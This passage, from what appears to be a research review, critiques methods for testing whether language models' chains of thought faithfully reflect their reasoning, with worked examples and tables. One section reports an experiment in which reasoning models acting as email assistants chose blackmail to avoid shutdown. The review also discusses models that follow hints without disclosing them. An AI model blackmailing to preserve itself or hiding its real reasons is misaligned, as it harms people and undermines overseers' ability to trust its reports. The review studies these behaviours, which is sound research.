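- the change in log probability, ln p − ln p′, which depends on the proportion by which the probability falls;
- the answer flip, which is 1 if a different answer becomes the most likely and 0 otherwise.

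The table shows how they can disagree. The cases are invented.

| p | p′ | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.49 | No |
| 52% | 46%, with another option at 52% | 0.06 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 3.9 | Yes |
| 98% | 0.02% | 0.98 | 8.5 | Yes |

The first edit had a much larger effect than the second, but only the second changed the answer. If the first row described 35 of 100 answers in one language and 4 of 100 in another, and the edit had no effect on the rest, a researcher who counted flips would find none in either language and report no difference. The last two rows show why the paper mainly uses log probability. Once an answer's probability has fallen close to zero, the plain change in probability is near its maximum and hardly distinguishes a large effect from a larger one.

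Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, made the same objection to an earlier test that adds a word to the question. That test counts a shift from 49% to 51% in an answer's probability as an effect, but not a shift from 1% to 49%. The problem has since reappeared in tests with images. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test that removes an object from a picture and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. One of its scores counts a failure only when the answer flips and the explanation omits the object. Flips were rare, so the score was often close to perfect whatever the explanations contained.

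In the multilingual study, the choice of measure matters most for Qwen. For each model, Resck and colleagues correlated reliance with the amount of text in the language, separately for the two kinds of question, and subtracted one correlation from the other. A negative gap supports the hypothesis. Qwen's gap was −0.09 by log probability and 0.01 by flips. Even the log-probability gap was small, and by that measure Qwen's reliance did not rise on knowledge questions as the amount of text fell, so the difference between the measures is weak evidence that flips were too coarse to detect an effect.

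Probability measures also have a weakness, because the same disturbance is easier to detect in an uncertain answer. Suppose an edit halves the odds in favour of the original answer. An answer at 99.9% falls to 99.8%, a change below the study's threshold for movement, while an answer at 93% falls to 87%, a change well above it. In English, 93% of the answers started above 99%, compared with 63% in Yoruba. Some of the rise from 4% to 35% could therefore reflect lower certainty rather than greater use of the reasoning.

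The fitted lines imply that, from English to Yoruba, the share of moved answers rises by about 34 points on knowledge questions and 16 on reasoning questions. If the rise on reasoning questions has nothing to do with recall, and the same causes act on both kinds of question, then about half of the rise on knowledge questions has a cause other than recall. The difference between the two kinds of question is harder to attribute to falling confidence, since confidence fell at almost the same rate on both.

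A harmless edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym, would help here by showing how often any small change to the input changes an answer. As a control of this kind, the image study passed pictures through the same editing program without removing anything. These pictures shifted the answers less than the ones with an object removed.

### Few languages and missing answers

The study has thousands of answers but only eight languages. Six of them have fairly similar amounts of text available, so Swahili and Yoruba provide most of the range. To allow for the small number of languages in their significance tests, Resck and colleagues reassigned the eight amounts of text to the languages in all 40,320 possible orders and counted how often the slope was at least as extreme as the observed one. This prevents the many answers from making the result look more certain than eight languages allow,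 but it can't show that other languages with little text would behave like Swahili and Yoruba.

The models also often failed to produce a usable chain of thought and answer. The share of valid outputs fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba, and it varied greatly between models.

| Model | Valid in Swahili | Valid in Yoruba | Gap by log probability | Gap by flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 6% | 4% | −0.56 | −0.52 |
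| Llama 3.1 | 73% | 13% | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 85% | 53% | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 76% | 69% | −0.09 | 0.01 |

The gap measured by log probability is largest for Aya, which produced the fewest valid answers in Yoruba (about 54 to 1,347 questions), and smallest for Qwen, which produced the most (about 930). The model with the best data therefore gives the weakest support on this measure. But four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the order is different when the gap is measured by flips. The main analysis gives each model equal weight, which keeps Qwen from dominating but makes the result sensitive to Aya's few answers.

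The paper's own checks support the same conclusion. The difference between the slopes for inserted mistakes shrinks from −0.17 to −0.06 without Aya and Llama and is no longer significant. It also loses significance when the analysis includes only edits that changed a single word, as instructed. Only 67% of the English edits and 56% of the Yoruba edits followed that instruction, and some of the others rewrote or shortened the text. The slope on knowledge questions alone stays significant in both checks. Filler text gives the most consistent difference, which is significant in 19 of 21 analyses, and it doesn't require a second model to write the edit.

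The count of 80 against 9 avoids part of the problem by comparing only questions with a valid answer in both languages. But these data don't show whether the Yoruba questions that produced no valid answer would have given different results.

### The exception when the text is cut

The hypothesis predicts that reliance on the chain of thought for knowledge questions rises as the amount of text in the language falls. When Resck and colleagues kept only the first third of the chain of thought, it did not rise significantly. For reasoning questions, reliance was higher in languages with more text. The difference between the slopes for the two kinds of question, −0.31, was the largest for any edit, but it should not count as support because it came mainly from the reasoning questions, where the hypothesis predicts no trend.

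The length of the chain of thought doesn't explain the exception, since controlling for it left the slopes about the same. Poor reasoning might explain it. Across all subjects, 31% of the valid Yoruba answers were right, compared with 25% for guessing, and cutting an unproductive calculation may have little effect. The trend on reasoning questions is also no longer significant without Aya and Llama, so the exception depends on the same sparse data as much of the main result.

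Low accuracy creates a more direct problem for tests that measure a fall in accuracy. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited reasoning about school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Cutting the last third of the reasoning lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 43 percentage points in English and 3 in Swahili. The drop in Swahili could only be small because the model solved so few Swahili problems before the cut. As a share of its original accuracy, the model lost more in Swahili (67%) than in English (51%).

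When Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence, a 32-billion-parameter model gave the wrong number 12% of the time in English and 40% to 61% of the time in the other ten languages. These are reasoning problems, on which the hypothesis predicts little difference between languages. English did not stand out in the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model may have been able to solve many of the problems silently in English. If so, the effect of changing the text depends on whether a model can reach the answer without it, by recall or by calculation, rather than on whether the problem tests knowledge or reasoning.

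### Uncertain answers within one language

If recall explains the English result, mistakes should have more effect on answers that the model was less sure of. Mistakes did have more effect in languages where the model was less confident on average. For inserted mistakes on knowledge questions, the correlation between a language's average confidence and its average reliance was −0.97, but the average correlation within languages was −0.01. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears inside each group. Resck and colleagues conclude that the link between confidence and reliance holds across languages, not across individual answers.

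They found a similar contrast over 216 combinations of edit, measure and kind of question. The average absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. But with only eight languages, the between-language average would be about 0.31 even if confidence and reliance were unrelated and normally distributed. The contrast is therefore less striking than it looks, although chance is unlikely to explain the correlation of −0.97.

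The missing correlation within languages is also a null result, and the way the study measured the model's confidence in its answer could have produced it. The study measured confidence after the chain of thought, which had often already stated the answer. A model that copies the answer from that text can be as certain as one that recalled the fact. The median probability was 1.00 to two decimal places, which leaves little variation to distinguish copying from recall.

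Confidence before any reasoning is a better sign of recall. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured it by asking three small models for an immediate answer. Their main example was a 7-billion-parameter model answering commonsense questions. Its chain of thought was more likely to support its first answer when it had been confident in that answer. The other study did not find this pattern within one language. Because Wan and colleagues did not edit the reasoning, their result shows how often an answer survives the reasoning, but not whether it depends on the text. They also averaged over groups of questions with similar confidence, which makes a correlation look stronger than it is for single questions.

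A direct test would combine the two methods. Researchers could ask each English knowledge question several times without a chain of thought, shuffling the options each time, and separate the questions the model reliably gets right from those it doesn't. They could then insert the same kind of mistake into its reasoning on both groups. If the English answers hold up because the model recalls them, the mistakes should change answers mainly in the second group. If the mistakes rarely change answers in either group, the English null result needs another explanation.

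## Reasoning models that recover from inserted errors

Resck and colleagues did not let their models write a correction after an edit. Reasoning models usually can, and they often do. When a model corrects an inserted error, its answer stays the same, as it would if the model had ignored its reasoning. But a model can only correct an error in its reasoning if it reads that reasoning.

### Answering at once or reasoning on

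In the library question, suppose the researcher changes the first step to "a quarter of 240 is 180" and deletes the steps after it. If the researcher lets the model continue writing, it may write "Wait, a quarter of 240 is 60" and answer (A) as before. If the model has to answer immediately instead, it can reach (A) only by recalling it or working it out without writing the steps.

Running both versions on the same question has four possible outcomes.

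| Answer given at once | Answer after more reasoning | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model uses the step and misses the error |
| Changes | Stays the same | The model uses the step and repairs the error when it has room |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model doesn't need the step, or the edit didn't matter |
| Stays the same | Changes | The model can answer silently but follows the error when it writes on |

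Most studies run only one version of the test. If the model always continues reasoning after the inserted error, an unchanged answer could mean either that it repaired the error or that it didn't need that step. If the model always has to answer immediately, the researcher can't tell whether it would have caught the error.

The text a model writes after an inserted error can help show whether its recovery was faithful. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) classified recoveries by whether the text gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. By that standard, "Wait, a quarter of 240 is 60" begins a faithful recovery. A model that writes "a third of 180 is 60" and then answers 20 has recovered unfaithfully, because its text supports a different answer. The paper reports evidence that distinct mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery.

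Even an explicit correction doesn't prove that the answer depended on the text. A model that had already reached the answer 20 without the text could reject 180 because it didn't match. To check, a researcher could delete the correction, leave the error in place and have the model answer immediately.

### Nine models and seven edits

The largest test of recovery comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They studied nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved. They edited each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and always let the same model continue. There were seven edits:

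- a correct next step written by another model;
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far;
- random characters scattered through the latest step;
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of the latest step;
- a wrong next step;
- an invented mathematical fact;
- the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

They sampled eight continuations after each edit. Their main score, majority robustness, is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight reached the correct answer. The table gives these scores for six of the models on the mathematics problems when the edit was made 10% of the way through.

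| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Wikipedia text | Unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85% | 82% | 73% | 83% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93% | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92% | 94% | 89% | 93% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99% | 93% | 49% |
| QwQ-32B | 99% | 99% | 85% | 97% |

The column for correct steps provides a baseline, since those edits contain no error to recover from. The smallest model scored 85% after a correct step and 82% after a wrong one, so the error accounts for only about three points of its 18% failure rate. In the other five models, a wrong step lowered the score by at most two points.

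Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models recover from all seven edits, but this is too general, since EXAONE-Deep-32B scored 49% after an early unrelated opening and 80% after a late one. The results for wrong steps support the conclusion well. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B was still right 99% of the time after five, while the smallest model fell from 63% after one to 46% after five.

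### Did the models repair the errors?

The length of the new reasoning suggests that models that answer correctly after a wrong step are not ignoring the step. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer than the original. A correct step changed the length by between −0.3% and 14%, and in each of these eight models it added less than a wrong one did. If a model ignored the inserted step, its reasoning should not get longer when the step was wrong.

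The comparison with correct steps is essential here too. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about 390% more after a wrong step but about 400% more after a correct one, so the error did not cause the extra length. Inserting Wikipedia text lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, and in seven of the nine models it had a larger effect than any other edit.

What the model writes after an edit also points to repair. In one problem, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine, and the model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the question. A judge model checked whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit cast doubt on what came before. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences cast such doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

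Von Recum and colleagues regard doubt as a central mechanism of recovery. To test this, they added the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. After an early unrelated opening, this raised the average score by 20.5 percentage points, so prompting doubt can cause recoveries that would not otherwise happen. After an early wrong step, it added only 0.9 points, but this is weak evidence about the role of doubt because most models were already near the maximum score.

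It is less clear that the models needed the reasoning they repaired. In another experiment, a different model took over after the edit, 30% of the way through the reasoning. QwQ-32B scored 97% when it continued the smallest model's reasoning and 99% when it continued its own. The smallest model scored 67% with QwQ-32B's reasoning and 65% with its own. The score depended almost entirely on which model finished the problem, so the first 30% of the text may have contributed little. A capable model could notice the error, discard the earlier work and solve the problem again from the question. It would still rely on written reasoning, but on the part written after the edit.

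### A paraphrase that did more harm than an error

The paraphrase was meant to be harmless, but it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Scores still stayed generally high. Only about 8% of sentences in the reasoning after the paraphrase expressed doubt, roughly half the normal share. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model removed expressions such as "Hmm" and "let me check", and that the tested model then continued in the same confident style and checked its work less.

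Some of the harm may have other causes. Another model compared 100 mathematics paraphrases with their originals and judged only 93 to be equivalent. The paraphrase also replaced all of the reasoning so far, whereas the other edits affected a single step. Less checking can't explain all of the harm, because although seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less after a paraphrase, the other two wrote more than three times as much.

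This matters for anyone who uses paraphrases as a control. If a paraphrase changes 4% of answers and a wrong step changes 2%, subtracting the first from the second gives an effect of −2%. The researcher might conclude that the content of the reasoning doesn't matter, even though the model used that content to catch the error. A correct step in the same place is a better control for a wrong one, because the two edits are alike in length and origin.

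### Two routes to the same answer

An answer can also survive the removal of a step because the rest of the text is enough. Suppose the model solves the library question in two ways:

1. A quarter of 240 is 60.
2. A third of 60 is 20.
3. Also, a third of a quarter is a twelfth.
4. A twelfth of 240 is 20.

Suppose too that this model can't do any arithmetic silently. When it has to answer, it copies the result from its text.

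| Steps removed | Steps that still give the result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 4 | (A) |
| 1 or 3 | 2 and 4 | (A) |
| 2 | 4 | (A) |
| 4 | 2 | (A) |
| 2 and 4 | None | A guess |

Removing any single step from a chain of thought can leave the model's answer unchanged even when the model depends completely on the text. This happens when the chain states its answer twice, even if it uses only one method to reach it.

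Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, then asked for the answer again, given the question and the remaining sentences. Step necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, unlike CoT necessity, which concerns the chain of thought as a whole. They also measured step sufficiency, the share of steps that lead to the original answer when shown alone with the question. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, its step necessity was 0.1% and its step sufficiency was 98.2%, a pattern they call decorative reasoning.

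They considered redundancy as an alternative explanation and rejected it. If the text contains k independent routes, each enough to reach the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most one route in k. From this they derive

step necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/(step necessity)

with the last figure rounded up. They then argue that a step necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes to a choice between two options. Since that is absurd, they conclude that redundancy can't explain the results for the models they call decorative.

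The argument fails because the formula sets an upper limit on k, not a lower one. A step necessity of 0.1% allows any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. The formula is also far too loose, because disrupting one route doesn't change the answer while another remains. For the library example, it allows a step necessity of up to 50%, but the true value is zero. Two complete routes can therefore produce the result that Basu and Chakraborty thought would take a thousand.

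Redundancy is therefore still possible, but the results on the reviews have a simpler explanation. The prompt showed the review again, so a model could classify it without any reasoning. Without a chain of thought, Claude Opus was five percentage points more accurate on the reviews, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was one point more accurate. The models evidently didn't need the chain of thought, but as with truncation, this doesn't show that they ignored it when they had it.

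### Missing answers counted as changes

Redundancy would matter more for a model that needs its chain of thought. Basu and Chakraborty report that Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school mathematics problems without a chain of thought and 96% with one, yet had a step necessity of only 1.4%. They call this scaffolding and conclude that the structure of the reasoning helps but its content doesn't. That doesn't follow, because in the two-route example the content of the reasoning determines the answer even though no single step is necessary. Removing several steps together would test the claim.

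The scores without a chain of thought are also doubtful. On the reviews, Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% when it had to answer directly, and 0% in another test with three differently worded prompts. Guessing between positive and negative would score about 50%, so scores near zero suggest that most replies contained no usable answer, not that the model couldn't judge a review without reasoning.

The same problem may have made another model look more faithful. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest step necessity on the reviews, 88%, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But its step sufficiency was 1.6%, meaning that when given the whole review and one sentence of reasoning, it almost never repeated its original answer. Random guessing would have matched that answer about half the time. Shuffling the sentences changed 91% of its answers. All three figures would follow if o4-mini often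 returned no readable answer and the scoring counted this as a changed answer.

Such faults can have a large effect. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected one in the program that read the models' answers about news topics, Claude Opus's step necessity on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%. Studies that edit reasoning should therefore report unreadable replies separately from changed answers.

### Removed content that comes back

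A model that keeps reasoning after a deletion may write the deleted idea again. For example, if a researcher removes "a quarter of 240 is 60" and the model later writes "60 of the books are for children", the deletion has hardly changed the content of the reasoning.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by resampling. They keep the reasoning before a chosen sentence and have the model regenerate that sentence and everything after it 100 times. They then compare the outcomes of runs where the new sentence has a different meaning with those of runs that keep the original sentence.

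To check whether the idea reappears, they search each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one. If that sentence is similar enough, they resample from that point and search again. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until it no longer reappears. They can then measure the removed sentence's effect using only runs in which nothing similar appears later.

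They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. When they did not account for later repetition, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. When they excluded runs in which the idea returned, sentences that formed a plan had a clearly larger effect than the others. The simpler method missed this difference because the models often wrote the plan again.

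Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect. The effect was 0.001 to 0.003 on the scale Macar and colleagues use, which would shift an even choice between two outcomes by only a few percentage points. They call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences the models, since a goal the model holds but doesn't write down would remain after every sentence mentioning it was removed.

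### Inserted text and the model's own words

Resampling also avoids inserting text that the model would not have written. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Some were handwritten, some came from other models and others from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had effects close to zero on the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

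Immediately after the change, the model continued as if the text were unchanged in 24% to 28% of cases with inserted sentences and in 11% of cases with resampled ones. For example, it kept the same plan after the inserted sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this". After the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative", which referred to a particular idea, it dropped that idea. Resampled sentences may therefore have more effect partly because they are more specific, rather than because the model wrote them.

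If unfamiliar text has less influence, tests that insert mistakes understate how much a model relies on its own reasoning. The mistakes in von Recum and colleagues' study came from another model, so their results may also overstate how well models recover from their own errors. But the difference may be smaller in mathematics, where Macar and colleagues found that models ignored 9% of handwritten sentences and 32% of resampled ones, the reverse of the blackmail result.

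They also used resampling to study hints that a model follows without mentioning. They chose 40 MMLU questions on which a hint, in the form of a professor's opinion, swayed a 14-billion-parameter model. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that didn't mention the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain of thought, then the first two, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences, so the hint worked at least partly through the written reasoning, which pushed the model toward the hinted answer even without the hint. Models given a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint may have suppressed the kind of self-correction that von Recum and colleagues observed.

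### Editing the text or the activations

Edits to the text can also make a model appear to rely on its reasoning more than it does. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with edits to activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, and lookup tasks about invented names.

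Suppose the prompt says that Dapo's teacher is Rilm, Rilm's neighbour is Sorv and Kest's neighbour is Tund, then asks who the neighbour of Dapo's teacher is. The model writes "Step 1: Rilm" and "Step 2: Sorv". For the text edit, the researcher changes "Rilm" to "Kest", deletes what follows and lets the model continue. For the activation edit, the researcher leaves the word "Rilm" in place but replaces the model's activations at that word with those from a run in which it wrote "Kest". In both cases, the step counts as used only if the final answer becomes Tund. Requiring this specific answer excludes changes that occur only because the edit disrupted the model.

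For Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and activation edits in 76.9%. Activation edits at random places in the text did so in about 11%. In the direct comparison, only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases and only the activation edit did in 14, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference was largest on the easiest tasks, falling from 20.2 points with two lookups to 6.6 points with six.

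Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that tests that edit the reasoning text overstate how much the model used its written steps. A model may get its answer directly from the prompt and still follow a changed word when it rereads its text. This is most plausible for short lookups, which are the easiest to do without writing out steps.

But activation edits may also understate reliance. The researchers replaced activations at one layer, so information that the model had already read at earlier layers remained. As a check, they used the same method on the facts in the prompt. The names were invented, so the model had no other source for the answer, yet these edits produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases. This miss rate of about 17% could account for the whole average gap of 11 points.

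It could less easily explain the 20-point gap, but the trend is also hard to interpret. The activation score stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, so the gap widened on short lookups because text edits succeeded more often there. If the model had bypassed its written steps more on easy tasks, the activation score should have fallen, unless something else offset the fall. Qwen3-1.7B's activation score, by contrast, dropped from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

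These models rarely repaired the changed name, whereas the models that von Recum and colleagues tested nearly always recovered from a wrong step. The lookup prompt required a fixed format of numbered steps, which left the models little room to reconsider, and it included other facts about the false name, so they could continue from it. A similar edit can therefore change most answers in one study and almost none in another, depending partly on whether the task encourages the model to check its work.

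Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text edits as upper limits on how much a model uses its reasoning. This is unsafe because the scores are too low when the model repairs an edit, relies on redundant steps or reintroduces an idea that was removed. Scores can also be too high on a short lookup in a fixed format, where a changed answer may overstate how much the model used its original text. On a long mathematics problem with room for checking, the model may be using its reasoning even if its answer doesn't change.

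## Checking the tests on reasoning whose cause is known

Editing a chain of thought can make a model appear to rely on its reasoning less or more than it does, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers can check for such errors by running the same test on cases where they know what caused the answer. In such checks, several popular tests performed no better than guessing, and one tended to give the opposite of the correct result.

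### What a positive control adds

A positive control is a case where researchers know the effect exists, which they use to show that their test can detect it. Suppose a search of 200 chains of thought finds no unfaithful reasoning. If the search catches every case, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. The researcher then adds 40 chains she knows are unfaithful, and the search flags 10. It catches about a quarter of such cases, so the upper limit on the true rate rises to 6%. With only 40 controls, the share it catches could be as low as 13%, which would put the limit near 12%.

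She also needs chains that she knows to be faithful, because a search that flagged every chain would catch all 40. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Zaman and Srivastava found that a judge model agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 chains of thought, but the error rates they report imply that it found only 5 of the 16 chains that acknowledged the hint. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the humans on 84. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated their main comparisons using only chains with no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

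Controls are harder to find for faithfulness itself, because nobody can observe the process that a chain of thought is supposed to reflect. Researchers have to create the cause themselves or use a substitute for it, such as human judgment.

### Models edited to have a known reason

One way to create a known cause is to edit the facts a model relies on. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses pairs of edited models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one model is edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and the other to treat London as the capital. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second.

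Given a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, a good metric should score the faithful one higher. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does so, and guessing would give 50%. The study tested seven metrics, including Lanham and colleagues' four edits, on two models and four kinds of task. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Metrics that measured a change in probability did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed.

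Ties may explain part of that difference. The edited model can answer "no" without an explanation, so replacing either explanation with dots may leave the answer unchanged. A metric that counts only changed answers would then give both explanations the same score. Diagnosticity counts a pair as correct only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so it treats a tie as a failure, just as it does a wrong ranking, even though a tie shows only that the metric is too coarse to rank the pair.

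These controls are also partly artificial. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edit by stating the false fact in the prompt. They also supplied the explanations themselves, because an edited model doesn't always mention the changed fact. So although the reason is known, the text is not what the model would have written.

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) builds its known cases from correct immediate answers and from responses that follow a wrong hint. A response that follows a wrong hint has an identifiable cause. A correct immediate answer shows that the model can solve the problem without a chain of thought, which is weaker evidence about how it answers when it writes one. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that metrics that alter the reasoning text scored below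 chance on these cases. A metric that scores below chance responds to something, but tends to rank the cases in the wrong order.

### A score that runs opposite to human labels

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal using human labels. The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench*, for which Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected chains of thought from four models on logic, algebra, biology and general factual questions. Two experts in language model reasoning looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or a one-sided explanation. They discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97.

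High agreement shows that the two experts applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria may still fail to identify unfaithful reasoning, because the experts saw only the text and not the process that produced it. Their labels are therefore a weaker control than an edited model.

The metric that ran backwards is the dataset's step-removal score. It removes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer:

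score = (|p − p₁| + |p − p₂| + … + |p − p_T|) / T

Here T is the number of steps, p is the probability of the answer given the full chain of thought, and p₁ is its probability without step 1. Suppose a model gives option (A) a probability of 0.95 with both steps of the library calculation, 0.93 without one and 0.85 without the other. The changes are 0.02 and 0.10, so the score is 0.06. A higher score is meant to indicate a more faithful chain.

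Angdembay and colleagues measured each test by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the test rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across 633 chains from two models, the step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349 (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389), so it rated the unfaithful chain as the more faithful one in about 65% of pairs.

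The reversal came mainly from correct answers, where the average score was 0.230 for chains that the experts considered faithful and 0.405 for those they considered unfaithful. For incorrect answers, the averages were 0.371 and 0.397. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a model that justified an answer it couldn't derive depends on the text.

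On this account, the score measures reliance, which was lowest for the reasoning that human readers trusted most. A researcher who took a small effect of deletion as a sign of unfaithfulness would have judged the wrong chains unfaithful. The labels could also be wrong, because a neat derivation of a correct answer will look faithful to a reader even if the answer was fixed before the model wrote the derivation.

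### No detectable signal on incorrect answers

In the released data, 233 of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful (69%) led to incorrect answers, though the counts in Shen and colleagues' paper give 52%. Predicting the labels only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the metrics. The experts may have known which answers were wrong, which could have influenced their judgments.

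Angdembay and colleagues therefore looked at correct and incorrect answers separately. The table shows AUROCs with 95% intervals. "Reversed" means a high score counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, contrary to the metric's purpose.

| Test | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.667 (0.592–0.736) | 0.530 (0.462–0.598) |
| Change in the answer as the text grows, reversed | 0.659 (0.588–0.730) | 0.481 (0.408–0.549) |
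| Steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.626 (0.556–0.696) | 0.541 (0.476–0.608) |
| Number of steps | 0.622 (0.552–0.691) | 0.547 (0.480–0.615) |
| Judge model (GPT-4o-mini), larger sample | 0.830 (0.786–0.872) | 0.679 (0.633–0.721) |

For incorrect answers, every interval except the judge's includes 0.5. This null result comes from 270 chains, and the intervals extend to about 0.6, so these tests could still have a modest ability to detect unfaithful reasoning. When Angdembay and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers directly, the difference was significant for step removal and for change in the answer, but not for unsupported steps.

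The null result could also mean that the labels for incorrect answers are mostly noise. The judge model is a kind of positive control, because it reached 0.635 on the same 270 chains (interval 0.568 to 0.702), so the labels must contain something that a test can detect. But the judge's instructions describe much the same signs that the experts looked for, so its success may show only that it agrees with them. A probe of Llama 3.1's internal activity reached 0.67 on that model's incorrect answers, which is harder to explain by shared criteria. The same method found nothing significant in Qwen2.5.

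Angdembay and colleagues used hints to build a second set of cases that didn't depend on human labels. They gave a model the right answer as a hint on questions it had got wrong, and kept the chains in which it switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with chains for questions the model had solved unaided. Step removal again tended to rate the hinted chains as more faithful than the unaided ones, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

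This comparison is not fully independent. The chains counted as genuine all come from questions the model could already solve. Deleting a step from those chains should change little, so the selection itself favours a reversed score. Llama solved 59% of the hinted questions when it tried them once more without a hint, so the hint may not have caused many of the switches. The design also counts a chain as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint, an assumption that Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

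### Tracing a hint through the written reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to divide the hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer into a part that passes through the chain of thought and a part that doesn't.

The analysis needs two chains of thought for each question, one written without the hint and one with it. The researchers use only cases where the chain written with the hint doesn't mention the hint. They then combine each version of the question with each chain and read off the probability. In the library example, where the teacher's hint points to (C), the results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

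| Question shown | Chain of thought supplied | Probability of (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 3% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 70% |
| With the hint | Written with the hint | 85% |

Adding the hint while keeping the original chain raises the probability from 3% to 10%, a direct effect of 7 points. Supplying the chain that the hint produced, without the hint itself, raises it to 70%, an indirect effect of 67 points. The full change, with both the hint and the altered chain, is 82 points. The two effects account for 74 of these, and the other 8 appear only when both are present.

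If the chain of thought had no effect on the answer, supplying a chain written with the hint, but without the hint itself, would change nothing. With a professor's opinion as the hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata named the answer, and smaller when black squares marked it. In Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the chains written with that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

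An indirect effect shows that the text influences the answer, but not that every step does. A chain of thought sometimes states its conclusion, and a model given that chain may copy it. Macar and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence experiment is more informative here, because the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually. If the chain written without the hint ends by stating the original answer, the model may repeat that answer, which would make the hint's direct effect look weaker than it was.

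### Other metrics as witnesses for the defence

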